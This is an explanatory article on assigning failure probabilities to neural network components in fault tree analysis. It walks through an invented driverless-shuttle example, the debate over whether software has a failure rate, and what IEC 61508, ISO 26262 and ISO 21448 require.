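# Assigning failure probabilities to neural network components in fault trees

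## Fault trees, failure rates and neural network errors

Fault tree analysis is a method for finding the ways a system can reach a particular undesired outcome and calculating the probability of that outcome. The analyst starts from the outcome, such as a vehicle failing to brake, and works backwards through its causes to events simple enough to be given probabilities, such as a stuck valve, a broken wire or an operator's mistake. For mechanical and electronic parts, engineers usually take these probabilities from records of how often similar parts have failed. Neural networks, which are programs that acquire their behaviour by training on examples, fit less easily into a fault tree. A network produces correct outputs for some inputs and wrong outputs for others, and it does not wear out as a physical part does. An engineer who includes one in a fault tree has to express its pattern of errors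 as a single number.

Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, dates fault tree analysis to 1962, when Bell Telephone Laboratories introduced it to assess the Minuteman intercontinental missile. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later published what became the leading manual, the *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981). NASA's manual, *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), reports that early in the Apollo project the calculated chance of landing astronauts on the moon and bringing them home was so low that the agency gave up quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986.

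### Building the tree

The top event of a fault tree is the undesired outcome, and its wording sets the scope of the rest of the tree. Lundteigen recommends naming the object, the failure and the circumstances, as in a train that leaves the station without permission while the signal is red. Gates below the top event show how causes combine. The output of an OR gate occurs if at least one of its inputs occurs, and the output of an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. The branches end in basic events, which are causes that the analyst assigns probabilities to and does not break down further. Every event in the tree is binary, meaning that it either happens or does not.

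Stamatelatos and colleagues advise developing a fault tree at least to the level at which failure data exist, and further if systems depend on one another below that level. Nobody has failure data for the millions of internal numbers in a neural network, so the network most naturally enters the tree whole, as one basic event. Stamatelatos and colleagues also caution that a tree covers only the faults that contribute to its top event and that the analyst judges realistic.

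As an invented example, a driverless shuttle runs on a university campus. A camera feeds images to a neural network, the detector, which detects pedestrians and triggers the brakes. A separate laser scanner stops the shuttle if something is close in front of it. The top event is "the shuttle does not brake for a pedestrian", and its probability is per encounter. An encounter is one occasion on which the detector must recognise a pedestrian over many successive images. Three basic events can contribute to the top event.

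| Basic event | Symbol | Invented probability per encounter |
|---|---|---|
| The braking hardware fails | H | 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) |
| The neural detector misses the pedestrian | N | 10⁻³ (one in a thousand) |
| The laser stop fails | B | 10⁻² (one in a hundred) |

An OR gate sits directly under the top event. One of its inputs is H, because brake failure alone causes the top event. The other is an AND gate that joins N and B, because a pedestrian the detector misses is in danger only if the laser stop also fails.

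A cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any event from it would leave a combination that is no longer enough. The shuttle has two minimal cut sets, H alone and N together with B. H and N together also form a cut set, but not a minimal one, because H is enough by itself. A list of minimal cut sets is useful even before anyone has assigned numbers to the events. Lundteigen gives the example of a fire-water system with two pumps that run off the same engine. Failure of both pumps is one minimal cut set and failure of the engine alone is another, so the second pump gives no protection against engine failure.

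### The arithmetic

For an AND gate with inputs X and Y, the probability of the output is

P(X and Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X).

If the two events are independent, P(Y given X) equals P(Y) and the formula becomes a plain product. If they are not, the product can come out far too low: where Y always accompanies X, the true value is P(X) itself. For an OR gate the formula is

P(X or Y) = P(X) + P(Y) − P(X and Y).

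When both events are rare, the last term is tiny, so analysts leave it out. The remaining sum can only overestimate the probability, which is preferable to underestimating it in safety work.

To evaluate a whole tree, most software multiplies the probabilities within each minimal cut set and then adds up the products. Stamatelatos and colleagues put the error of this shortcut at no more than about 10 percent when the basic events have probabilities below 0.1, and they recommend a more exact method when the sum of the cut sets exceeds 0.1. The shuttle is well inside those limits. With N and B independent, which the example simply stipulates,

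P(top event) ≈ H + N × B = 10⁻⁶ + (10⁻³ × 10⁻²) = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵,

or eleven failures to brake in a million encounters. The omitted overlap would change the result by one part in about a million. Ten of the eleven failures come from the cut set that contains the neural detector.

Before deployment, engineers use such a tree to predict from the basic events how often the top event will occur. After an accident, investigators use it to judge which possible cause most probably led to the top event.

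### Rates per hour and probabilities per demand

Hardware figures such as H usually start from a failure rate λ, the expected number of failures per unit of time. The standard assumption is that λ is constant, so a part that still works today is no more likely to fail in the next hour than it was a year ago. Real parts have a roughly constant failure rate only in the middle of their lives. The rate starts high because of manufacturing and installation defects, levels off, and rises again as the parts wear, a pattern known as the bathtub curve. A constant rate therefore assumes that early testing has removed the defective parts and that the operator replaces the rest before they wear out.

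With a constant rate, the probability that a part fails within a time t is

P = 1 − e^(−λt),

which is close to λt as long as λt stays below 0.1. One of Lundteigen's examples has a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, or one failure in 10,000 hours on average. Over 500 hours the exact formula gives 0.049 and the shortcut 0.05.

The quality of an estimate of λ depends on its source. Stamatelatos and colleagues rank the sources from records of the same component on actual missions, the best, to standard reliability handbooks, the worst. They also distinguish the statistical uncertainty in a recorded rate from the uncertainty about whether that rate applies to the component and environment being analyzed. They say the second uncertainty can often be much larger.

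Some failures depend little on elapsed time. A relief valve, for example, sits idle until the pressure rises and must then open. Engineers describe such failures with a probability of failure on demand (pfd), the probability that a component fails on a randomly chosen occasion when the system needs it. A pfd of 10⁻³ means an average of one failure per thousand demands, whether those demands take a day or ten years. To convert a pfd into failures per hour, engineers need to know the number of demands per hour.

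Mixing up the two units can make a probability wrong by a factor of more than two hundred. The sample data in the NASA handbook include a burst disk on the Space Shuttle, a thin plate that must rupture when the pressure behind it gets too high. The data give the figure 2.55 × 10⁻⁵ for each of three ways the disk can fail, but not always in the same unit. For leakage to the outside, the figure is a rate per hour, which gives a probability of about 0.0055 over an exposure of 217.5 hours. For failure to burst, the exposure is a single unit, so the probability remains 0.0000255.

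IEC 61508, the general international standard for the functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable systems, uses nearly the same name, PFD in capitals, for a different quantity. Its PFD is an unavailability, which is the probability that the equipment is not working at the moment of a demand. This measure suits a standby device that can break unnoticed between inspections. The device's unavailability starts near zero after each inspection and grows until the next, with an average of about λT/2 for a failure rate λ and an inspection interval T. A device with a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and a yearly inspection averages about 0.0044.

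The chapter *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* points out that a program can be running, and so fully available, and still give the wrong answer. If demands come far enough apart for the program to restart between them, its average unavailability is zero but its pfd is not, so the chapter concludes that the two quantities are not comparable. The gap may be somewhat narrower, because a note to the standard's definition, which the chapter reproduces, counts failures caused by the demand towards the average PFD and gives them their own probability per demand. For the shuttle, N is a pfd in the per-demand sense, since the detector is switched on and working as built when it misses the pedestrian.

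### Random hardware failures and systematic failures

IEC 61508 divides all failures into two classes, whose definitions Lundteigen and Rausand reproduce in *Failures and Failure Classification*. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from hardware degradation, such as corrosion or fatigue. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a particular cause, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures, documentation or something similar can eliminate it. Lundteigen gives the example of a smoke detector in the wrong place, which never detects smoke although the device has no fault. These definitions come from the 2010 edition. A draft third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), would add terms for artificial intelligence, and The 61508 Association's *Standards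 Development* page lists publication as expected in early 2027.

The standard classifies all software failures as systematic because software does not physically degrade. The chapter on modes of operation argues that probability still has a place in their analysis, because the inputs to a deterministic program may arrive at random. For example, suppose a booking program always mishandles 29 February but handles every other date correctly. A customer who books for a date picked at random from a four-year cycle meets the error with probability 1 in 1,461. Lundteigen and Rausand likewise allow that systematic failures may count as random when the condition that triggers them arises at random.

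The boundary between random and systematic failures is less clear in practice than in theory. The ISO/TR 12489 definition reproduced in the IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* entry covers failures that depend on demand as well as on time, and it includes human slips due to stress or inattention. Lundteigen expects systematic faults to be the largest contributor to the failure rates that operators of safety equipment observe. Manufacturers exclude these faults from their published figures, but operators often repair them without removing the cause, so the faults recur and end up in the statistics. A recorded failure rate for a valve or a sensor may therefore already include many failures unrelated to degradation.

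### What the network contributes

A neural network is in essence a long sequence of simple calculations. The camera image enters as a list of numbers that give the brightness of each colour at each point. A first layer of the network multiplies these numbers by other numbers, the weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple function, for example one that replaces negative values with zero. The results go to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights, and the last layer produces a score for the presence of a pedestrian. If the score exceeds a threshold, the shuttle brakes. Nobody writes the weights by hand. During training, an algorithm compares the network's scores with the correct labels for a large collection of images and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, over and over again. Afterwards the engineers freeze the weights,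 and from then on the network is a fixed mathematical function. An identical image leads through identical multiplications to an identical score, apart from small rounding differences on some processors. (Generative models, which often pick their outputs partly by chance, are a separate case.)

If the detector misses a woman behind an open umbrella in one image, it will miss her in that image however often the engineers run it. A second copy of the same network would miss her too. Lundteigen and Rausand describe the general pattern, in which redundant channels that share a systematic fault fail together when the condition that triggers it occurs. Her next step produces a slightly different image, in which the network may well detect her. This is one reason to count encounters rather than single images.

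The random element is the encounter, which varies in who steps onto the path, their clothes, the light and the distance. N is the probability that the detector misses the person in an encounter drawn from the shuttle's actual service. It depends on the campus and the weather as much as on the network's weights, so the same network could have quite different values of N at noon in June and on a wet evening in November. Engineers disagree about whether the two IEC classes fit such errors at all.

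An engineer can estimate H from the failure records of brake components, and the manufacturer of the laser stop can estimate B by triggering the device thousands of times and counting the failures. The value of 10⁻³ for N is not based on comparable records or tests, though it accounts for ten-elevenths of the result.

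## Deciding whether a neural network has a failure rate

Engineers have argued since the 1970s about whether software can have a failure rate, and the same argument now applies to neural networks. Opponents point out that a program always fails on the same inputs, which leaves nothing random to measure. Supporters agree about the inputs but reply that nobody knows when the next failure-causing one will arrive. If the opponents are right, no test could improve the value of 10⁻³ for N in the shuttle's tree, because there would be no true value for it to approximate.

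### The case against a number

The detector's repeatable misses are systematic failures in the IEC 61508 sense, and engineers in several industries do not assign probabilities to such failures. Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that in civil aviation, numerical limits on failure probability apply only to hardware. For software, engineers choose a development assurance level, which determines how rigorous the development process must be. The recommended fault trees contain no basic events for software errors. Risk analysts in other fields often left software out too. Zhu (2005) wrote in *Integrating Software Behavior into Dynamic Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that the practice of the time "overwhelmingly neglects" software's contribution to risk.

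The aviation approach has a good record. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, report that no investigation had attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to a failure to implement requirements in software developed under DO-178B, the 1992 guidance for airborne software, or its successor. Where software did contribute to accidents, it correctly implemented requirements that turned out to be unsafe. An Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993 partly because its software was required to hold back the spoilers and thrust reversers until both main landing gear legs registered weight. A failure rate for the program would not have revealed this hazard, because the program met its requirements.

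Singpurwalla (1995), in *The failure rate of software*, argues that it generally makes no mathematical sense to talk about the failure rate of a piece of software. One way to see why is to consider the failure rate at a single moment, which is the chance that an item fails in the next short interval, given that it has worked so far, divided by the length of the interval. For a valve, this rate changes smoothly over time. But a deterministic program with a known series of inputs fails at a definite moment or not at all. If it fails, all the probability is concentrated at that moment, so the rate there is not finite. Singpurwalla discusses the need for models that include such concentrations of probability, called "point masses".

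Even where a failure rate makes sense, Singpurwalla holds that it exists only in the software engineer's mind. Two engineers who know different things about a program may then give it different rates without either being wrong. The rate also depends on how long the program has to run and when the engineer makes the assessment, so it can change after the engineer reads a test report. Singpurwalla challenged the statistical treatment of software failures in a reliability journal 27 years before Daniels and Tudor stated that no academic paper had done so.

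In *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)* (2015), Nick Tudor argues that the concept of reliability doesn't apply to software because programs don't wear out over time. In his example, a wing may carry the same range of loads for years while stress builds up around a defect, until those loads break it. Engineers can measure how long this takes and state a mean time between failures. Tudor argues that nothing builds up this way in a program, which fails the first time it meets the wrong circumstances and every time after that. To the objection that one could calculate the probability of meeting those circumstances, he replies that any figure would be more or less a guess, because nobody knows what the defect is. If the engineers knew, they would have removed it.

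### The case for a probability

Bev Littlewood accepts that software fails systematically. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* (2015), he argues that its failures are still uncertain because nobody can predict which inputs will arrive or when one will make the program fail. Failures therefore occur partly by chance, as a stochastic process, and engineers can describe them with the measures they use for hardware. He adds that people ask how reliable a system is, and that saying good engineers built it with good methods does not answer that question.

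The chapter *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* turns this into a construction that a reader can follow step by step:

1. Take a deterministic program that always starts from the same internal state, and a specification that gives the correct output for every input.
2. Each time the program runs, put a ball into an urn and write the input on it. The ball is white if the output matched the specification and black if it did not.
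3. Inputs that occur often in service end up on many balls, and rare inputs on few.
4. Draw a ball at random, note its colour, put it back, stir and draw again.

The balls in the urn never change colour, just as the program never changes its answer to a given input, but the draws are still random. Over many draws, the proportion of black balls drawn approaches the proportion in the urn. Such a series is a Bernoulli process, which consists of independent trials with two possible outcomes and a constant probability of each. According to the chapter, this approach has been successful in assessing the protection software of British nuclear power plants.

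The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faced the same question when nuclear plants began to replace analogue controls with digital ones. In 2008 it asked Brookhaven National Laboratory to convene a workshop of specialists in software reliability and risk assessment. The NRC's *Development of Quantitative Software Reliability Models for Digital Protection Systems* (2013) reports that the experts described software failure as "basically a deterministic process" but justified probabilistic models because nobody can account for all the variables involved. They agreed that software fails, that its failures can be treated probabilistically, and that software failure rates and probabilities are meaningful and can be included in reliability models of digital systems.

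They agreed on the principle but not on a method. The 2013 report still found no consensus on how to model digital systems in nuclear risk assessments. Members of an international task group that met in October 2008 had also agreed that analysts need to account for software failures, but NRC slides on the group's work record a range of opinions on methods and a shortage of data.

### Objections and replies

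In March 2015 a draft by Peter Ladkin and Littlewood set off a long dispute on a mailing list for safety engineers. Tudor objected there that the environment is random, but that this does not make the execution of software random. Littlewood replied that this was his point, because if the environment delivers failure-causing inputs at random, the software fails at random. They agree on the facts but disagree about what to call "random". A fault tree needs only the probability that the detector misses the pedestrian, and that event is equally uncertain whether the uncertainty comes from the network or its environment.

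The argument from wear applies to rates per hour, but *Software Reliability Theory* notes that engineers can count program runs or transactions instead of time. This also avoids the problem of lumps of probability at single moments, because a probability per encounter is not a density over time. Engineers can still convert it to an hourly rate. At 20 encounters an hour, an N of 10⁻³ gives 0.02 misses per hour, or one every 50 hours on average. In this sense a network can have a failure rate, but the rate depends partly on traffic, so the same detector would have a lower hourly rate on a quieter campus.

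The failure probability can be estimated by counting failures in tests, contrary to Tudor's remark that the number must be a guess. Similarly, one can estimate the share of black balls in an urn by drawing from it, without knowing why any particular ball is black. But the tests have to resemble future service, and most of the serious objections concern this condition.

Daniels and Tudor describe a program that adds one to a counter on every run and produces a wrong output when the counter overflows. It works 65,535 times and then is certain to fail. An engineer who had watched all the successful runs would have been very confident in it just before the failure. The probability of success was not constant, because the program kept the count from one run to the next. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, restrict their method to programs that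 have no such memory or whose memory returns to a known state between demands. They relax this restriction a little by treating everything a program receives between two resets as one long input. A function that detects a rapid temperature rise has to remember earlier readings, but the whole sequence of readings can count as a single demand. Similarly, the series of images in one encounter can count as a single input to the shuttle's detector.

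Another of Daniels and Tudor's examples is a continuously running program that mishandles 29 February. If it had started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then failed on 29 February 2020. The booking program had the same defect, but it had a useful failure probability because its customers picked dates at random. The running program processes dates in calendar order, so its four years of operation are not a random sample of dates, and it has no useful failure probability.

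Ladkin and Littlewood are at least as strict as their critics about changes in use. They require future inputs to have exactly the same distribution as the recorded ones, and they reject "similar" as too weak. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches the program into a maintenance mode, where it no longer performs its normal function. Records of ordinary operation will not contain that combination. If it occurs occasionally in a new application, the program will occasionally fail, even if the old and new inputs match in every other respect. They also describe software whose developers assured the assessors that it did not depend on satellite positioning signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended.

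Jensen (2015) raised a deeper objection in reply to Littlewood, who had written that probability is the only candidate for a calculus of uncertainty. Jensen, who had spent decades on military systems, answered that other formalisms exist and that failures in combat are seldom realistically stochastic, because they are interdependent and competitive. An opponent who looks for inputs that defeat a system does not choose them with a steady frequency. Ladkin took a similar view of computer security in *Failure Modes in ML* (2019), where he wrote that security risk has no well-defined probability that anyone could hope to measure.

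Much of the disagreement is therefore about how often the necessary conditions hold. Littlewood does not claim that they hold for every system, and he and Ladkin concede that little, if any, safety-related software is completely memoryless. Daniels and Tudor call the Bernoulli model fundamentally flawed but accept that its assumption may be justified for a simple interlock that stores nothing. A frozen image network is closer to that interlock than most software is. The network in Pai's aviation example has no feedback loops and keeps no record of earlier images, so its response depends only on the current image.

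### The definition of the number

For a program, Ladkin and Littlewood define the pfd over inputs selected at random from the distribution in service. Pai writes the same quantity for a trained network as a sum:

pfd = Σ w(x) × P(x).

The sum runs over all possible inputs x. The term w(x) is 1 if the network's output for x is wrong and 0 if it is right, and P(x) is the probability that x occurs in use. The distribution P is called the operational profile. A frozen network is deterministic, as the opponents emphasise, so w never changes, but which inputs occur in use is random, and P describes that randomness.

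As a toy calculation with invented figures, suppose the shuttle's detector meets only three kinds of encounter and each kind behaves like a single input.

| Encounter | Output wrong? w(x) | Share on a dry campus | Share on a rainy campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in plain view | 0 | 0.950 | 0.800 |
| Pedestrian in poor light | 0 | 0.049 | 0.195 |
| Pedestrian behind an open umbrella | 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

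On the dry campus the sum is 0.001, the value of N in the tree. On the rainy campus it is 0.005, although the network's weights are the same. With H and B unchanged, the probability of the top event rises from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter. A pfd quoted for a detector is therefore incomplete unless the profile is also given.

The failure rate of ordinary software also depends on how it is used. Jalote and Murphy (2004), in *Reliability Growth in Software Products*, report that the failure rate users observe falls over time even if nobody corrects the bugs. Bishop showed in *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles* that a large defect can stay hidden for a long time if the inputs in service seldom reach it. A count of defects is therefore a poor substitute for a pfd. According to NRC records, a review subcommittee was sceptical of researchers'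 proposal to have experts translate the density of faults in nuclear software into failure rates, partly because the translation is difficult.

The formula also shows that the smaller the claimed pfd, the more closely two profiles have to agree, and the more exactly the engineer has to know the profile. Suppose one encounter in a thousand on a new campus is of a kind that never occurred on the old one, and the rest are as before. In the worst case the detector misses all of the new kind, which raises the pfd by almost exactly 10⁻³. A pfd of 10⁻³ would double, and a claimed pfd of 10⁻⁶ would be wrong by a factor of about a thousand.

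The operational profile also has to fit the event's place in the tree. The NRC's 2013 report calls the plant conditions under which the software has to act in a given accident scenario a "context", and allows each context its own profile. In the shuttle's tree, a miss by the detector matters only when the laser stop has also failed. If the laser stop usually fails because of rain, most of the encounters relevant to N happen in rain.

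### Why it equals generalisation error

Machine learning researchers have their own name for this quantity. They judge a network with a loss function, which assigns a penalty to each output. The generalisation error is the average penalty over the whole distribution of inputs x and correct answers y:

R = Σ loss(f(x), y) × P(x, y),

where f(x) is the network's output. The simplest penalty is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. If each input has exactly one correct answer, the loss is just w(x), and adding up the probabilities over y leaves Σ w(x) × P(x). This is the pfd, and Pai proves the equality as a theorem for networks that sort inputs into two classes.

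The equality has limits that matter in a fault tree. It holds for the zero-one loss, but engineers usually train networks with smoother penalties that also reflect how confident a wrong output was, and a low value of such a penalty is not a failure probability. The general error also counts false alarms, which N does not. Pai therefore considers only situations in which the object is present, so that the only possible error is a miss. His theorem concerns single images, so an engineer needs a further step to apply it to encounters.

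The assumption of one correct answer per input can fail as well. A distant person and a life-size poster of one, each a few pixels high, may produce the same image. Then w(x) becomes the probability that the output is wrong given the image, a value between 0 and 1, and the sum works as before.

R is a property of the network and its environment. It cannot be observed directly because nobody knows P(x, y) exactly. Developers can estimate R with the held-out test error, which is the share of wrong outputs on labelled data they did not use to build the network. The estimate is good only if the test data resemble the data the network will encounter in service.

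### How networks differ from other software

The urn construction needs a specification that gives the correct output for every input. A programmer can write one for an interlock, but nobody can write a rule that determines which arrangements of pixels contain a pedestrian, and Pai notes that the true relation between inputs and outputs is usually unknown. Engineers rely instead on people who label images, or on a separate record of who was on the path. Labellers may disagree about a person half hidden by a van, and each decision about how to label such an image changes w(x) and therefore the pfd.

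This gap weakens the case against assigning a failure probability as much as the case for it. Daniels and Tudor would replace failure statistics with better requirements and with formal methods, which prove mathematically that software meets a precise statement of what it should do. An engineer can prove some narrow properties of a network, such as that a slight change in brightness leaves the output for a particular image unchanged, but "detects pedestrians" is not precise enough to prove. Aviation engineers can leave conventional software out of the fault tree because another form of assurance covers it, but the detector's main task has no such assurance. Pai's tree reflects this difference by leaving out logic errors in the conventional software but including a basic event for insufficient performance of the component that contains the network, with a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.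 Pai acknowledges that this departs from recommended practice. The limit is a target for the developers, who need separate evidence to show that they have met it.

A neural network's errors may also be distributed differently from those of a conventional program. Bishop gives experimental and theoretical evidence that the failure-causing inputs of conventional programs form contiguous regions, which he calls "blob" defects. Daniels and Tudor add that defects cluster in a few components and near the limits of parameters, so testers know where to look. In one numerical library, typically 80 percent of the components had no known defect. Testers have no comparable guide for an image network. Changes to an image that a person would hardly notice can make a correct output wrong, so the failure-causing inputs may lie in many small regions scattered among inputs the network handles correctly.

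Scattered errors make it hard to rule out failures by inspection, but a probability may describe them well. If a program's only bug is that it mishandles 29 February, its probability of failure on demand (pfd) depends entirely on how often that date arises. No single error has that much influence on a network's pfd when thousands of small input regions contribute to it. This advantage shrinks where many errors share a condition such as fog.

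A programmer who finds a bug can usually correct the line that causes it. Engineers cannot correct a detector's miss this way, because the output depends on a very large number of weights that also produce the correct outputs. They can retrain the network with more images of umbrellas, but this changes weights throughout the network and may introduce errors elsewhere. They therefore deploy networks that they know to be imperfect. In Pai's example, the network may miss a runway sign in up to one image in ten, and a run of images makes up for the misses. Tudor's objection that engineers would have removed any defect they knew of is much weaker here, because developers normally have a list of observed errors that the network still makes.

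Some engineers doubt that the word "systematic" fits. In the 2019 exchange, Bruce Hunter thought it too early to dismiss machine learning failures as just systematic, though he traced them to deterministic causes in the learning process, the environment and the data. Ladkin questioned the determinism because he doubted anyone could determine the effect of rounding errors over so many calculations. The answer makes little difference to the pfd. The urn chapter allows for a program with a random step by using the distribution of its outputs, so w(x) again becomes a probability between 0 and 1. Generative models need the same extension on a larger scale.

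### Chance and ignorance

Singpurwalla claims that a failure rate is personal. The usual answer is to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is about which inputs will arrive, and it would remain even if the engineer knew w for every possible image. Epistemic uncertainty is the assessor's ignorance of the true pfd, and evidence can reduce it. Littlewood uses both terms and treats aleatory uncertainty as an inevitable property of the failure process. On this view the pfd depends on the network and its profile, not on the assessor, though the assessor's beliefs about the pfd are as personal as Singpurwalla says. A strict subjectivist would reject an objective pfd even in principle, but would also reject an objective failure rate for a valve, so the objection is not specific to networks.

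The distinction affects the arithmetic. Suppose an assessor thinks the detector's pfd is equally likely to be 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻², and that encounters are independent for a given pfd. The probability of a miss on the next encounter is the average, 0.00505. Using that average as the pfd for a thousand encounters would wrongly give only a 0.6 percent chance of no misses. The assessor's beliefs imply a 45 percent chance, nearly all of it from the possibility that the pfd is 10⁻⁴. If the thousand encounters do pass without a miss, the probability that the pfd is 10⁻² falls from one half to about 1 in 20,000. That record removes most of the assessor's uncertainty about the pfd, but it doesn't help predict which pedestrian the detector will miss next.

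An entry of "N = 10⁻³" in a fault tree can therefore mean a measured frequency, an average over someone's beliefs or a limit a designer hopes to meet. Reviewers should ask which it is.

### When to assign a number

An engineer can defend a number for a neural network if all of the following hold:

- The event has a definition clear enough for two people with the full record of an encounter to agree on whether it occurred.
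- The network is frozen, and it either starts each demand from the same internal state or receives everything it remembers as part of the input.
- The engineer can describe the operational profile and has reason to expect it to last for as long as the claim does.
- Nobody is selecting inputs in order to make the network fail.
- Evidence from that profile exists or is obtainable, and whoever collects it can detect every failure.

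The first four conditions give the pfd a meaning, and the fifth allows the engineer to estimate its value. A long-run proportion can exist even if encounters are not independent, so independence is not one of the conditions. It matters when the engineer estimates the proportion or predicts a run of encounters. A failure probability can also be meaningful even if nobody can demonstrate it. Littlewood thinks that probably nobody will be able to claim a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour for a new system before it enters service, although the claim has a clear meaning.

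N can meet these conditions in ordinary service on a familiar campus. It does not meet them when a student wears a pattern designed to confuse detectors, because no profile describes how often someone will try this or how well it will work. It also does not meet them during a month of building work that fills the paths with people and equipment unlike anything in the records. In such cases the engineer can keep the miss in the tree as a qualitative event, without a probability. The minimal cut sets still show that the laser stop is then the only protection against a miss. To calculate the risk without relying on the network, the engineer can set the probability of N to 1, which assumes that the miss always happens. The probability of the top event is then about 10⁻², or one failure to brake in a hundred encounters, and the campus would have to decide whether to run the shuttle at that level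 of risk.

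## Finding out what the safety standards ask for

Even where N has a clear meaning, the safety standard that applies to the product may not require a value for it. Standards for industrial equipment, road vehicles and aircraft set numerical limits on random hardware failures, but for conventional software they rely mostly on a rigorous development process. Neither approach suits neural networks well, so standards bodies and the European aviation regulator have published separate documents on machine learning since 2021. These documents differ on whether an engineer must estimate a failure probability.

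### General industry

IEC 61508 applies to safety functions, which are tasks that equipment performs to reduce risk, such as stopping the shuttle for a pedestrian. Engineers assign each safety function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs) based on how much it must reduce risk. The 2010 edition sets a range of permitted failure measures for each level.

| Level | Average PFD, for demands no more than once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for more frequent or continuous use |
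|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The shuttle has 20 encounters an hour, so the hourly column applies. At that rate, the detector's N of 10⁻³ per encounter gives 0.02 misses per hour, which is 2,000 times the upper limit for SIL 1. The same N is easy to mistake for SIL 2 if it is read from the wrong column. Even with the laser stop included, the shuttle fails to brake 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour, which is 22 times the SIL 1 limit.

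Manufacturers use component failure rates to calculate whether the hardware stays within its band. For software, the level determines which development techniques the standard recommends and how strongly. Following the recommendations for SIL 3 does not show that a program fails less than once in ten million hours. The 2010 edition hardly covers machine learning. Its tables of techniques list artificial intelligence as a way of correcting faults and advise against it at SIL 2 and above.

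Part 7 of the standard offers a statistical alternative in its Annex D. Engineers can use it to derive a failure probability for existing software from tests or earlier use, under these conditions:

- The test inputs have the same distribution as the inputs in operation.
- The test runs are statistically independent with regard to the cause of a failure.
- An adequate mechanism detects any failure that occurs.
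- There are more than 100 test cases.
- None of them produces a failure.

The annex is informative, so nobody has to use it to comply. None of its conditions requires that a person wrote the program, and a frozen network could in principle meet them all. The last condition is the hardest to meet. To support a pfd of 10⁻³ with 99 percent confidence, the software has to handle about 4,600 demands without a failure. A detector with a pfd of exactly 10⁻³ has a 1 percent chance of doing so, and it would need a pfd of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ to have an even chance. Developers of image networks usually see some errors in a test of that size, so they need methods that allow for failures.

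The third edition that The 61508 Association expects in early 2027 may change these provisions. Until then, the general guidance on AI is in a separate technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), which contains no requirements. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), summarises how the report classifies AI systems by usage level and technology class. The usage level reflects the kind of task the system performs. The technology class reflects how complex the problem is and how well existing standards transfer to the technology. Class I covers AI for which the existing standards are sufficient. An engineer who has classified a detector knows which safety requirements are relevant but still has no failure probability for it. The designated successor to the report is ISO/IEC TS 22440, and a separate project, ISO/IEC 42118, deals with assessing the reliability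 of AI systems. Readers who rely on these documents should record the edition and stage, because drafts can change before publication.

### Road vehicles

Car makers work with two older standards that divide hazards by cause. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, which are performance limits that can lead to harm even when nothing is broken. If the detector works as built and still misses the woman behind the umbrella, the miss falls under ISO 21448.

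Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by the severity of the possible injuries, the probability of being in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and the difficulty of controlling it. These ratings determine whether the hazard gets an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D or only "quality management" (QM), which means it needs no ASIL. O'Brien (2025), a safety engineer at the certification company exida, explains that a higher ASIL requires stricter design and validation and a lower probability of hardware failure. In the 2018 edition, the usual target for random hardware failures that violate a safety goal is below 10⁻⁷ per hour at ASIL C and below 10⁻⁸ per hour at ASIL D.

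Suppose assessors gave the shuttle's failure to brake the highest rating on all three scales, which results in ASIL D. If H consists entirely of electronic faults, it amounts to 2 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour at 20 encounters an hour. This is 2,000 times the target, so the shuttle would need better brakes. The calculation would leave out N, although N contributes to most of the failures in the tree.

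ISO 21448 (2022) fills this gap, but doesn't set a fixed number. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The developer first chooses an acceptance criterion, which may be qualitative or quantitative. One common principle is that the automated function must be at least as safe as a competent human driver or the system it replaces. Another is that its safety benefits must outweigh any new risks. The developer then breaks the criterion down into validation targets for classes of driving situations, and tests the vehicle against them in simulation, on a track or on the road.

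A low rating under ISO 26262 does not exempt a component from this procedure. Abbaspour and colleagues analyze a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. If the perception software mistakes a similar road nearby for the motorway, it may offer the feature where it is unsafe. The ISO 26262 analysis rated this hazard QM, partly because the driver remains responsible. But severity and difficulty of control were both above zero, so ISO 21448 still required assessing the remaining risk.

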